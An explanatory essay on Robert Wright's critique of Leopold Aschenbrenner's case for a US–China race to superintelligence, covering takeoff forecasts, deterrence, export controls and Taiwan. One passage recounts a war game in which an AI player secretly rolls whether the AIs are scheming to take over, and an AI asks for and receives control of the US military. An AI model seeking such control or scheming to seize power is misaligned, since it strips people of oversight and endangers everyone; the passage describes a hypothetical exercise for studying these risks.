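# Robert Wright's Critique of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

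## What does "Situational Awareness" propose, and where does Robert Wright answer it?

*Situational Awareness* is a 165-page series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence, released in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expects AI to overtake people at nearly every kind of thinking by the end of the decade, and he argues that the United States must get there before China. Robert Wright, a journalist who publishes the NonZero Newsletter, thinks that a race would make America less safe and that Washington should seek an understanding with Beijing instead. Both men believe that AI will be enormously powerful and complain that hardly anyone has grasped how much is coming.

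Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated at nineteen as valedictorian, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. At OpenAI he joined the Superalignment team, which studied how people might keep control of AI systems smarter than themselves. The company later disbanded the team. In a blog post also titled *Situational Awareness*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls getting to know Aschenbrenner on that team and says that he left "under disputed circumstances". Aaronson ranks Aschenbrenner's essay among the most extraordinary documents he has read.

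### The argument in five steps

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive by about 2027. AGI means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that a skilled person can do. According to an unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Aschenbrenner reaches this date by extending existing trends in computing power, spending, algorithms and energy use.
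2. An intelligence explosion will follow. Once AI does the research that improves AI, progress will jump from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every cognitive task. The summary puts the interval at about one year.
3. Whoever leads on superintelligence will hold a decisive advantage, a lead so large that its holder could defeat or coerce any rival.
4. China can compete, by building its own computing power and by stealing what it lacks from American labs.
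5. The United States must therefore lock down its AI labs, build superintelligence through a government-led effort that Aschenbrenner calls The Project, and keep a coalition of democracies well ahead.

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner reasons that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then be as decisive as the coalition's was. If the intelligence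 explosion is very fast, he thinks a lead of months could be enough.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that a lead would defeat even a nuclear deterrent. He says better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow these developments. The Gulf War provides no evidence for this claim about deterrence, so it rests on forecasts about weapons that nobody has built.

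Aschenbrenner praises the American export controls that limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. But he doubts that they are enough to stop China from competing with the leading American and British labs, as many people in 2024 thought they were. Chinese factories could already make chips with the 7-nanometre process, which was no longer state of the art but was good enough for the A100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. He estimates that Huawei's equivalent gave two to three times less performance for the money. His figures imply that even tripling the cost of manufacturing chips would add no more than about a quarter to the cost of a data centre. Manufacturing, including memory and packaging, makes up less than 20 percent of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips make up 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre, so manufacturing accounts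 for at most about 12 percent of the total.

Electricity matters more to Aschenbrenner. The largest training cluster he foresees would cost a trillion dollars and draw 100 gigawatts, and over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He expects Western labs to be far ahead in algorithms, an advantage that could soon be equivalent to having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he thinks their security is so poor that China could take the key ideas, some of which a person could pass on in an hour's phone call. Worse, in his view, spies could copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and China could then start its own intelligence explosion.

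An early piece of evidence supports Aschenbrenner's view that China can compete. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (November 2024), the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, discussed a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had appeared about nine weeks after OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length. Labenz judged the Chinese model weaker than o1 and could not rule out theft, but his best guess was that China simply has good researchers. If Labenz is right, tighter security at San Francisco's AI labs would slow China less than Aschenbrenner hopes.

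Aschenbrenner wants the labs to tighten security soon, because he wrote that they risked leaking key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. He also wants the big computing clusters built on American soil rather than in "dictatorships that offer easy money", and he holds that the labs have a duty to work with the military and the intelligence agencies. The Project goes further than these measures. Philipp Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, describes it as a government takeover of the leading labs, and notes that the case for it depends on rapid gains in capability, decisive military stakes and AI that stays controllable. In the introduction to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says he expects both The Project and a contest with the Chinese Communist Party, which will be an all-out race "if we're lucky" and an all-out war if not.

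### Dictators, safety margins and treaties

These arguments justify a race only if it matters who wins. Aschenbrenner argues that it does, because superintelligence could free a dictator from depending on people. Past dictators needed soldiers, who could mutiny, and policemen, who could refuse to shoot. A ruler with superintelligence could replace both with robots that always obey, and could use AI systems with near-perfect lie detection to check every citizen for dissent. He concludes that this would remove everything that has ended dictatorships before.

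Aschenbrenner adds that his worry goes beyond a belief that American values are better. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a world that can still experiment and correct its mistakes. This argument is more careful than the essay's talk of the "free world" might suggest. He is also careful, up to a point, about China's aims, writing that he does not know its leaders' intentions. He then lists their record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong, mass surveillance and the threats to Taiwan, and concludes that nobody should bet on their restraint.

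Aschenbrenner, a former Superalignment researcher, gives safety as the second reason for wanting a lead. During an intelligence explosion, engineers would be trying to control systems that are quickly becoming smarter than they are. They might need to stop for six months at a critical moment, or to move a large share of their computing power from making the AI more capable to making it trustworthy. A country two years ahead could do this and keep its lead, but a country two months ahead would be overtaken during the pause. Aschenbrenner says the leader could "cash in" part of its lead, so on his account racing now makes it possible to go slowly later. He also thinks a lead would help stop weapons of mass destruction from spreading. North Korea already has a biological weapons programme, and he asks what it would do with millions of superintelligent researchers.

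Aschenbrenner calls the idea that the two governments could agree to go slowly together "fanciful". He argues that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a few months' delay could leave it behind for good, so the same belief that led both sides to negotiate would tempt each to cheat. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when the superpowers cut their arsenals deeply but kept thousands of warheads each, so a side that secretly built some more would have gained little. Agreements to disarm almost completely, or agreements made while technology is changing fast, lack that protection, and he cites the naval limits agreed after the First World War as a case where disarmament made matters less stable. An AI agreement would lack it too if a lead of months is decisive, because a secret crash programme could then win everything.

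Aschenbrenner does eventually want a deal with China. Once it is clear that the United States will win the race, he wants it to offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He proposes this partly because a losing China might otherwise attack, and he concedes that the incentives to strike first will at the outset be "tremendous". Wright also envisions a bargain with China, but he and Aschenbrenner disagree over whether it should come before the race or after an American victory.

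### Robert Wright before the essay

Wright has long written about evolution, religion and technology. He founded the video-interview site Bloggingheads.tv, which Fortune (2026) describes as years ahead of the podcast boom. In 1983 he interviewed the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for an article on AI that Wright now says missed the point of Hinton's work.

Robert Wright named his newsletter after his book "Nonzero", published in 2000. The title comes from game theory. Chess is a zero-sum game, since one player's win is the other's loss. In a non-zero-sum situation, both sides can gain, as trading partners do, or both can lose, as two countries would in a nuclear war. Kaiser Kuo, in *But China!*, an episode of his podcast on Chinese affairs, summarizes the book's thesis as the claim that non-zero-sum logic pushes evolution, both of living things and of cultures, in a particular direction.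 Wright therefore sees the growth of cooperation over ever larger distances as a long-run pattern in history. A reader of "Nonzero" would expect him to ask what both sides could lose in any rivalry.

Wright's other great theme is cognitive empathy, his term for working out how another party sees things, without necessarily sharing its feelings or approving of its aims. He had planned a book on it before he turned his attention to AI. In *The God We Deserve*, a second conversation with Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution, he uses Iran as an example. American leaders had called Iran part of an "axis of evil" and then occupied neighboring Iraq, with which Iran had fought a huge war. Iran's leaders saw this as a threat to the regime's existence. Wright says that understanding their view does not excuse Iran for encouraging militias to kill American soldiers, but would have helped Washington predict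 what Iran would do.

Both themes underlie an article that Wright published a year before Aschenbrenner's essay. In *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, Wright (2023) was responding to a Senate hearing at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that companies should need a federal licence to build the most powerful AIs. Wright thought such domestic rules were not enough and called for a change in foreign policy as large as the one that followed George Kennan's 1947 article, in which the American diplomat argued for "containing" the Soviet Union. This time, he wrote, the change should be toward engagement, with the United States drawing China into an international effort to guide the technology. The subtitle called a cold war between the two AI superpowers "a recipe for apocalypse". Wright's argument does not depend on machines going rogue, because he thought the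 social upheaval that AI would bring within a few years was reason enough, even for readers who doubt the worst scenarios.

### Where Wright answers Aschenbrenner

Wright's critique is scattered. The fullest known answer to Aschenbrenner by name is a podcast conversation, and much of what bears on the essay Wright aimed at somebody else. In order of date:

- 7 June 2023: the article on foreign policy, which also ran in The Washington Post. It predates the essay, and its target is Washington's drift toward a cold war with China.
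- November 2024: "AI Surrenders to the Military-Industrial Complex", in his newsletter. The occasion was the decision of two AI companies, Anthropic and Meta, to work with the American military. By Wright's own account the important part concerned Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just set out a hard line on China in an essay called "Machines of Loving Grace".
- 26 November 2024: the first conversation with Labenz, which Wright released on his own podcast as Nonzero's *AI and the China Question* (2024). Here he discusses Aschenbrenner by name, several times.
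- 17 June 2026: the conversation with Kuo about "But China!", Wright's label for the claim that the United States cannot regulate AI because China would pull ahead.
- 23 June 2026: "The God Test", his book on AI. Two long interviews came out the same day, the second conversation with Labenz and one with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. In the latter, Rozenshtein and Wright (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the race to superintelligence chiefly as Amodei's position.
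- 20 November 2026: "It's Time to Start Governing AI", in the NonZero Newsletter, which argues for a national pause in AI.

Wright also discussed the dangers of the race with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*. Wright thought the conversation was important enough to send to all his newsletter's subscribers.

Aschenbrenner was a secondary subject even in the November 2024 conversation, which Bloggingheads.tv (2024) billed as a response to Amodei's "recent ideological self-disclosure". Wright brought in Aschenbrenner's essay as an earlier prominent statement of the same outlook. Three of Wright's complaints are directly about Aschenbrenner: that he leaves basic assumptions unstated, that he shows little familiarity with international affairs, and that China would have no reason to trust a generous offer after years of American pressure. Wright's warning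 that the export controls make an invasion of Taiwan more likely is directed at the Biden administration. When he questions whether China wants to impose its form of government on others, he is addressing Amodei and the foreign policy establishment, and he remarks that Aschenbrenner's scenario may not need that assumption.

Wright also tends to conflate Aschenbrenner's essay with Amodei's, which is a little unfair to both. Labenz told him that Amodei expects a less sudden rise to superintelligence than Aschenbrenner does. Wright said that the winner's advantage would not be mainly about weapons. His example, which he admitted making up on the spot, was an AI turning the Chinese public against its government through social media. Aschenbrenner's chapter, by contrast, repeatedly discusses drones, missile interceptors and the hunting of submarines.

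## Would reaching superintelligence first make the United States secure?

Wright made most of his case against racing as a route to safety in his November 2024 conversation with Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution. In 2026 he raised several of the same objections against Amodei.

### Does the plan need a sudden takeoff?

Wright asked Labenz how much of the hawks' case rests on the single assumption that AI crosses a threshold called AGI and then takes off. He thought many people in AI circles held this assumption, and that a lot changes if it is wrong. Labenz answered that a sudden jump was not the consensus, though a large majority took the possibility seriously.

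Aschenbrenner's figure of a century of military progress in less than a decade implies a speed-up of at least ten times. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which was the coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. If AI made military research only three times faster, a two-year lead would be worth six years. The United States would then have to stay seven to ten years ahead to match the Gulf War gap, which would give a rival a long time to copy or steal its technology or catch up.

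Aschenbrenner can reply that his argument doesn't depend on the fastest takeoff, because he wants a lead of years rather than months. He also expects robots to automate physical labour, so that economic growth could reach tens of percent a year and the leader's economy would be far larger than its rivals' within a decade. Wright partly concedes the point. He told Labenz that an AI as good as the best human in every job, copied at will, could produce a large burst of growth on its own. So a slower takeoff might still leave the leader with a large advantage, but it would weaken Aschenbrenner's argument that the temptation to cheat would wreck any treaty.

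Since 2024, the evidence on the speed of AI research has moved toward Aschenbrenner's view. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sharply shortened the AI timelines of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The main evidence was an estimate by METR, an evaluation group, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. The forecasters convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

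All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These numbers are uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous models had. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026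 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines, though every revision in 2026 was toward earlier dates.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took a contrary view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the November forecast. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Two of the three had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a separate species.

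They also doubt that AI is about to take over AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, which they plan to repeat regularly with better models, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers AI agents produced.

The two groups disagree about research, but Aschenbrenner's argument depends on more than research. METR's estimate concerns how fast AI improves inside one company. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison also requires weapons to be built, tested and given to trained forces, and the bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe would matter most at that stage. His answer is robot factories, but those would have to be built first. Wright's objection is therefore a weaker reason than it was to doubt a fast takeoff, but it remains strong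 against the claim that a fast takeoff would lead to military dominance, for which there is no comparable evidence.

Lifland and colleagues accept a timetable close to Aschenbrenner's but want the opposite policy. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher trustworthy. They also say that if America trains one soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and may get the model too.

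### The generous offer

Wright's second objection was aimed directly at Aschenbrenner. After holding China back for years, America would, in Wright's paraphrase, announce that "actually, we're nice guys". Wright saw no reason for China to believe this.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that Chinese leaders will negotiate, even if they have no goodwill toward the United States, because they will know they cannot win. His precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology, other countries accepted limits on weapons, and American military power backed the arrangement.

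This answers part of the objection, since a beaten rival may sign an agreement without any goodwill. But China would be giving up the race in exchange for a promise that America will not interfere in its affairs. By Aschenbrenner's account, America could by then destroy China's nuclear deterrent, so only its own restraint would make it keep that promise. The nuclear precedent doesn't help much, because the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and never had to depend on American restraint alone.

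Wright also doubted that the United States could follow one subtle strategy over several years, because it changes presidents often, and he noted that Donald Trump might be the president who had to carry it out. Aschenbrenner does not directly answer this objection in his chapter on the contest with China. His best reply would be that, on his timetable, most of the race fits within a single presidential term.

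The settlement doesn't fit, because a guarantee of non-interference has to last for decades. Wright is right about this, but the same objection applies to the joint agreement to slow AI down that he prefers. That agreement would also have to outlast the president who signed it, and Wright acknowledges that domestic politics can make the United States the unreliable partner.

Labenz had just heard how little thought the endgame was getting. At The Curve, a conference in Berkeley in November 2024, a former member of the national security establishment said he expected the government and the AI companies to form closer ties, production to move back to the United States, and China to be held down. Labenz asked how China would respond. The speaker said he had no good answer, and the most hopeful thing he could offer was that Trump likes to make deals.

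### A war game in Berkeley

At the same conference, Labenz took part in a four-hour war game, set in 2027, that Kokotajlo helped organize. AI began the year as a rather weak substitute for an office worker and ended it more powerful than people. China had fewer chips and stayed slightly behind the United States throughout. Players took the roles of the president, Congress, OpenAI and the other leading developers. Another player took the role of the AIs and secretly rolled dice at the start to determine whether they were benevolent or scheming to take over.

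Labenz played the AI companies' safety teams, the press and the public. The AIs passed his safety tests, though they sometimes behaved in ways nobody could explain. He decided that no experiment he could run in the time available would justify going ahead, so he demanded speed limits. The OpenAI player refused on the grounds that China would win. Labenz then had some of the safety staff resign and alert Congress, which set up a committee that did little. He also imagined mass protests and bombings of data centres, but these didn't slow anything down either.

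War came when China's leaders saw that they were about to run out of options. Labenz compared their position to Japan's after its oil was cut off. The players decided key events by each estimating the odds, then rolling dice against the average. They put America's chances of winning a war over Taiwan at roughly even, and certainly between one third and two thirds. Ships sank and chip factories stopped working. The AI told the president that it would win the war if it had control of the military, and the president agreed. It then made clear to everyone that China would lose if the fighting continued. China still had its nuclear weapons, but accepted a face-saving peace. The players learned only afterwards that the AI had been mostly benevolent.

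One run of a game like this is not enough to estimate how likely such a war is. The organizers built in the fast takeoff and the American lead, the players supplied the odds, and dice rolls decided the outcomes. With a different secret roll, the president would have handed the armed forces to an AI that was planning to seize power. The game was also not a fair test of Aschenbrenner's plan, because he warns against the kind of close race that the players had, and Labenz says they did not really try the generous offer.

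The game is better evidence of what people who take superintelligence seriously believe. The players did not expect a small American lead to settle a war, and the player in charge of the leading company refused a request to give up some of that lead for safety.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In the game, China attacked because it was about to lose. The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bases a theory of deterrence on the same incentive. A country that believes its rival is close to AGI, and that superintelligence will bring total dominance soon after, has strong reason to stop the rival first. It might sabotage data centres with a cyberattack, or do something more violent. The paper argues that governments that understand this will not try to gain dominance. It calls the result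 mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the attacker would be destroyed in return.

Wright discussed the paper with Hendrycks on the day it came out. By Wright's account, they agreed that a country nearing AGI may provoke an attack. They disagreed about whether fear of that attack would keep the peace. Wright doubts it would, even with the measures the paper proposes to make the arrangement more stable, though he realized afterwards he had never said so outright in the conversation.

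His reason is that the rules are much vaguer than in the nuclear case. A missile launch is fairly clear, but two governments can look at the same facts and disagree about whether one of them is "too close to dominance". Wright suspects, for example, that the chip export controls, which all three authors support, threaten China more than American officials realize. This kind of deterrence works only if each side usually knows when the other feels threatened, and he thinks the United States has historically been very bad at this. A further difficulty, which Labenz had pointed out in 2024, is that nobody can tell from outside what a data centre is doing. A government might therefore strike at a project that was no threat, or miss one that was.

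This argument hardly depends on the threshold itself. In June 2026, Wright told Rozenshtein and their listeners that he didn't know whether a lead of two or three months would become an enormous one, but that the situation is already volatile if both countries believe it would. This objection is better than his original one because a fast takeoff makes it stronger.

Aschenbrenner sees the same danger, writing in a footnote that there will be a limited window before the leader pulls away for good, and a big incentive to disable enemy computing clusters during that window. His remedy is to offer China a deal, but China would have a reason to strike as soon as its leaders expected to lose, which could well happen before Washington was sure enough of victory to make a generous offer. China might still hold back for fear of nuclear war, and clusters on American soil would be harder to attack than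 clusters abroad. But the plan would still depend on China's restraint at that moment, which makes it much riskier than the word "lead" suggests.

Labenz relayed the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's view that China had so far left Taiwan's chip factories alone because its leaders did not really expect a takeoff. If so, forecasts like the November 2026 one could make the world more dangerous by convincing those leaders that a takeoff is coming.

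### The costs of racing

Wright complained in 2024 that China hawks in AI rarely consider the downsides of a race, such as hurried safety tests, less openness between the United States and China, and faster upheaval at home.

The complaint is unfair to Aschenbrenner on safety tests. He wants a long lead partly so that America can pause, and he says that a narrow victory would probably be "pyrrhic". Labenz described similar reasoning to Wright on The Cognitive Revolution in June 2026, as his best understanding of thinking at Anthropic. On this view, making superhuman AI safe may take help from powerful AI, so a company should build a lead now and use it during the months when AI overtakes people. Labenz thought that the lead might be three to six months, in 2028 or 2029, and he didn't like the odds.

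Aschenbrenner thinks safety may require a six-month delay, and a company with a three-month buffer could not delay that long and stay in front. Wright replied to Labenz that people who understand how delicate the task is should want more time now. He also asked why Anthropic, which had long expected AI to start improving itself, was only then proposing to study what a slowdown or pause would take. Labenz said people had worked on the question for years, but he wasn't sure how far they had got.

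The effect of a race on openness is harder to judge. Wright thinks that checking an AI agreement would require far more insight into the other country than nuclear arms control did, and that a race destroys this insight. Aschenbrenner wants the labs locked down. These aims are partly compatible, because a government could guard its models' weights and still let inspectors see how much computing power a data centre uses and for what. But it would be much less likely to let them in while it saw their country as an enemy in a race for survival.

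Wright cares most about upheaval at home, but Aschenbrenner's chapter doesn't discuss lost jobs or political unrest in America. Wright expects AI to disrupt work, education, family life and mental health all at once. He told Shapira in *Robert Wright's New Book, The God Test, Launches Today* (2026) that disorder tends to bring authoritarians to power, as it did in Germany between the wars, and that AI would give them excellent tools. He was speaking of Amodei's plan, but the point applies equally to Aschenbrenner's, because a race meant to save America from a dictatorship abroad could help produce one at home. Wright also thinks China, which regulates more aggressively, would cope better with the upheaval.

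One historical case is weak support for such a large prediction, and competition with China is not the only reason AI is moving fast. Wright himself points out that labs compete with one another, as do the companies that buy from them. Ending the race with China would leave those pressures in place, but it would remove the argument he hears most often against regulating the labs.

### A threat to both countries

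Wright's last objection is that AI may endanger both countries in ways that neither can handle alone. He recalled the hope of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, that nations would come to see AI as a common challenge and govern it together. Wright said few hawks ask whether this view is right. In 2026 he gave Rozenshtein two examples, a terrorist who uses AI to build a biological weapon and a self-copying AI hacker that spreads across borders, either of which could hit a country that had won the race.

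Aschenbrenner does address this question, and concludes that only a dominant America could stop new weapons of mass destruction from spreading. He also argues against a treaty between equals by citing the poor record of cooperation on climate, which he considers a dramatically easier problem. Rozenshtein raised a similar objection with Wright, saying that even the fiercest hawk would like to cooperate with China if it were possible, so the issue is whether any institution could sustain cooperation. Wright conceded that this would be harder than nuclear arms control.

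Labenz offered some unfinished ideas. One was a jointly controlled island in the Pacific, with its own reactor and data centre and no internet connection, where researchers from both countries would work on safety. Another was to have chips report their location and whether they are training a new model or running an existing one. He admitted that each side would still suspect the other of pressing ahead in secret.

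That suspicion rules out cooperation only if cheating benefits the cheater. Aschenbrenner treats the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. This holds if the side that cheats can control the superintelligence it builds. If it can't, cheating leads to disaster for everyone, including the cheater, and a government that understood this would have little reason to race even if it expected its rival to.

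So the objection depends largely on how hard superintelligence will be to control, and on whether both governments agree about how hard it is. At The Curve, Labenz heard unpublished research that, by his summary, showed no existing control technique was robust. He hoped that vivid demonstrations of this kind might persuade Beijing as well as Washington. If they did, Aschenbrenner's main reason for calling a treaty "fanciful" would be much weaker. If researchers instead learn to control such systems reliably, governments would again be tempted to cheat, and an agreement would need inspections that could detect a secret project within months.

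## Is China the adversary that the case for a race assumes?

Such inspections would need some trust between the two governments, and Wright thinks American hawks have misjudged China's government. He argues that China may not have the ambition they attribute to it, and that treating it as an enemy makes it more likely to become one.

Wright's main target is Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Most of its 15,000 words describe the good AI could do, but Wright objects to a short passage on geopolitics. NonZero Newsletter's *Dario Amodei Isn't the Hero We Need* says Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to gain military superiority through export controls and advanced AI, and then make it last. He imagines an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Autocracies would get a share of the technology once they "give up competing with democracies".

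Wright told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that he couldn't work out what China would have to give up, since it should presumably still be free to compete in trade. Labenz couldn't tell whether the Chinese government was supposed to survive the deal.

### What does China want?

Wright suspected that Amodei shared the common assumption in Washington that China wants to impose its form of government on other countries. He said there was no good evidence for it. In his view, China wants other countries in its economic zone and their votes in international institutions, but as a rule it doesn't ask them to become authoritarian. He thinks the world's autocracies look like a single bloc partly because American sanctions push them together. He also thinks Americans are projecting, because the United States does try to remake other countries in its own image, through sanctions and sometimes,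 as in Iraq, by force.

Wright mentioned, as evidence on the other side, that China pressures Hollywood studios over maps that show its claims in the South China Sea, and he understood why Americans see this as interference. But a government that wants foreigners to accept its borders has a reason to pressure film studios even if it doesn't care how those foreigners are governed.

By June 2026, Wright was putting the claim more cautiously. In *"The God Test": AI as Cosmic Reckoning* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), he said it was "very unclear" to him that China had this goal. His main complaint was now that Washington rarely examines the assumption. He asked listeners to imagine a Martian deciding which country should not dominate AI. The Martian might notice that China had not invaded or bombed another country since 1979. By Wright's count, the United States had done so illegally at least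 once per president on average, and in the past year it had bombed Iran and invaded Venezuela. Wright said he wants a balance, and was not proposing that China dominate instead.

The comparison is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes the United States is restrained. But it is weak evidence about what China would do with superintelligence, because for most of the period since 1979 China, unlike the United States, could not have sent large forces far from its borders. Wright himself calls China's behaviour toward its neighbours at sea "heavy-handed".

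Amodei has not moved toward Wright's view. *Current Affairs* quotes him describing an "existential imperative" to stop the Chinese Communist Party from taking the lead in AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

As Wright acknowledged, this objection is less effective against Aschenbrenner's case. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner allows that a China with superintelligence might leave other countries alone, but he fears what a dictator could do. A government with a decisive advantage could get its way over trade, territory or foreign critics without changing any other country's constitution. The hard-nosed, transactional China that Wright describes might well do so.

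Wright's claim also doesn't address the fear that AI would make dictatorship permanent inside China. But Aschenbrenner's plan would do little to prevent that, because the deal he wants to offer China would leave the Party in charge of more than a billion people.

China's aims still matter to the decision, because a race risks war and loss of control of AI. Whether those risks are worth taking depends on how likely China is to abuse superintelligence. If a race carried neither risk, even a small chance of abuse might justify one. Most of the record that Aschenbrenner lists concerns repression at home. The exceptions are the threats to Taiwan, the police pressure on families whose children protest abroad, and the Party's wish for a "China-centric world order". These are good evidence that China coerces others when it can, but not that it wants to govern them.

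Nuclear history offers some support for the kind of balance Wright wants. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might be stabilizing, because the United States dropped the only atomic bombs ever used in war while it had a monopoly on them. This is thin evidence, since the monopoly lasted four more years without another bomb being used in war. Aschenbrenner would answer that a close race, with new weapons arriving every few months, would keep upsetting any balance.

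### The security dilemma

International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when one state's defensive steps look offensive to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe. War can follow even if neither side wanted it. Wright told Labenz that he had seen this pattern again and again since the first cold war. He thinks the idea of an existential struggle between democracies and autocracies becomes self-fulfilling.

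With AI, the spiral might go like this. The United States restricts chip sales because it fears a Chinese military equipped with advanced AI. Chinese leaders conclude that Washington wants to hold their country down, which American essays about forcing China to accept a deal seem to confirm, so they spend more on chips and AI. American officials take the spending as proof of hostile ambition and tighten the restrictions.

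Labenz had also noticed that Americans at The Curve expected China to expect American hostility, so they were already planning for China's response to it. Joshua Steinman, who served on the National Security Council in Trump's first term, had described this to him as the "physics" of the situation. Labenz replied that no physical law keeps the two countries in that situation.

Wright's remedy is cognitive empathy. He told Rozenshtein that Nicholas Burns, a former American ambassador to China, had failed to use it when he criticized Trump for not raising China's bullying of its neighbours at the 2026 summit in Beijing. Wright thought the Chinese would have laughed at such a complaint from a country that had just invaded Venezuela and blockaded Cuba. In his view, Burns had not considered how it would sound to them, which a diplomat needs to know even when the complaint is justified.

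The security dilemma explains a rivalry best when both sides mainly want to be safe, but Beijing and Washington want incompatible things over Taiwan. Beijing regards the island as a renegade province and says it may take it by force, while Washington sells the island weapons. Reassurance could make that dispute less dangerous but could not settle it, and a government that wanted to expand would welcome its rival's restraint. The security dilemma therefore fits the dispute over chips better than the one over Taiwan. Wright's most specific argument is that the chip dispute is making the Taiwan dispute worse.

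### How the export controls affect Taiwan

The world's most advanced AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Until a few years ago, both China and the West received them. Wright told Labenz that a war would probably have stopped production no matter who won. The United States might have bombed the factories as it retreated, or ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, might have withdrawn the support that keeps the machines running. Both sides would have lost their supply, so both had a reason to avoid war.

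The export controls took away most of China's share, and much of that reason with it. Wright imagines China's leaders reviewing every year whether to invade and finding one deterrent weaker, though he does not claim that they will attack at once. American weapons keep arriving in Taiwan, so waiting won't make an invasion easier. The controls have also pushed China to build its own chip industry, which might leave it better supplied than the West with less advanced chips after a war.

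The example below uses invented numbers to show how this works from China's side. A negative total means China does better by not invading.

| | Both countries get advanced chips | Controls cut China off | Controls cut China off, and China fears an American takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from taking Taiwan | +60 | +60 | +60 |
| Sanctions, military losses and other costs | −80 | −80 | −80 |
| China's loss of advanced chips | −30 | −5 | −5 |
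| Benefit of ending America's supply | 0 | 0 | +30 |
| **Total for China** | **−50** | **−25** | **+5** |

With these numbers, the controls halve the margin that deters an invasion, but invading is still not worthwhile for China. It becomes worthwhile only if China's leaders also see a benefit in stopping America's supply. Wright added this benefit in his newsletter's introduction to his conversation with Hendrycks, where he wrote that if the United States seemed well ahead and close to AGI, disabling the factories could become a Chinese goal in its own right.

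Wright saw no sign that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and his colleagues had thought this through. The argument also applies to Aschenbrenner, who calls the controls "incredibly prescient" but doesn't consider in his chapter whether they make an invasion more likely. He is well aware of the danger over Taiwan. He notes that AGI may arrive and China may be ready to invade around 2027, and he compares the island to a 1960 Berlin that held most of the world's uranium.

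Wright told Labenz that nobody could argue with the game theory. He is right about the direction of the effect, but the game theory doesn't establish its size. Wright conceded that an invasion would bring heavy sanctions on an economy already in trouble and harm China geopolitically in many ways. If the second row of the table read −300, losing or keeping the advanced chips would hardly matter. China has not invaded since the controls began, but the deterrent may still have weakened, since a deterrent can weaken a good deal before it fails.

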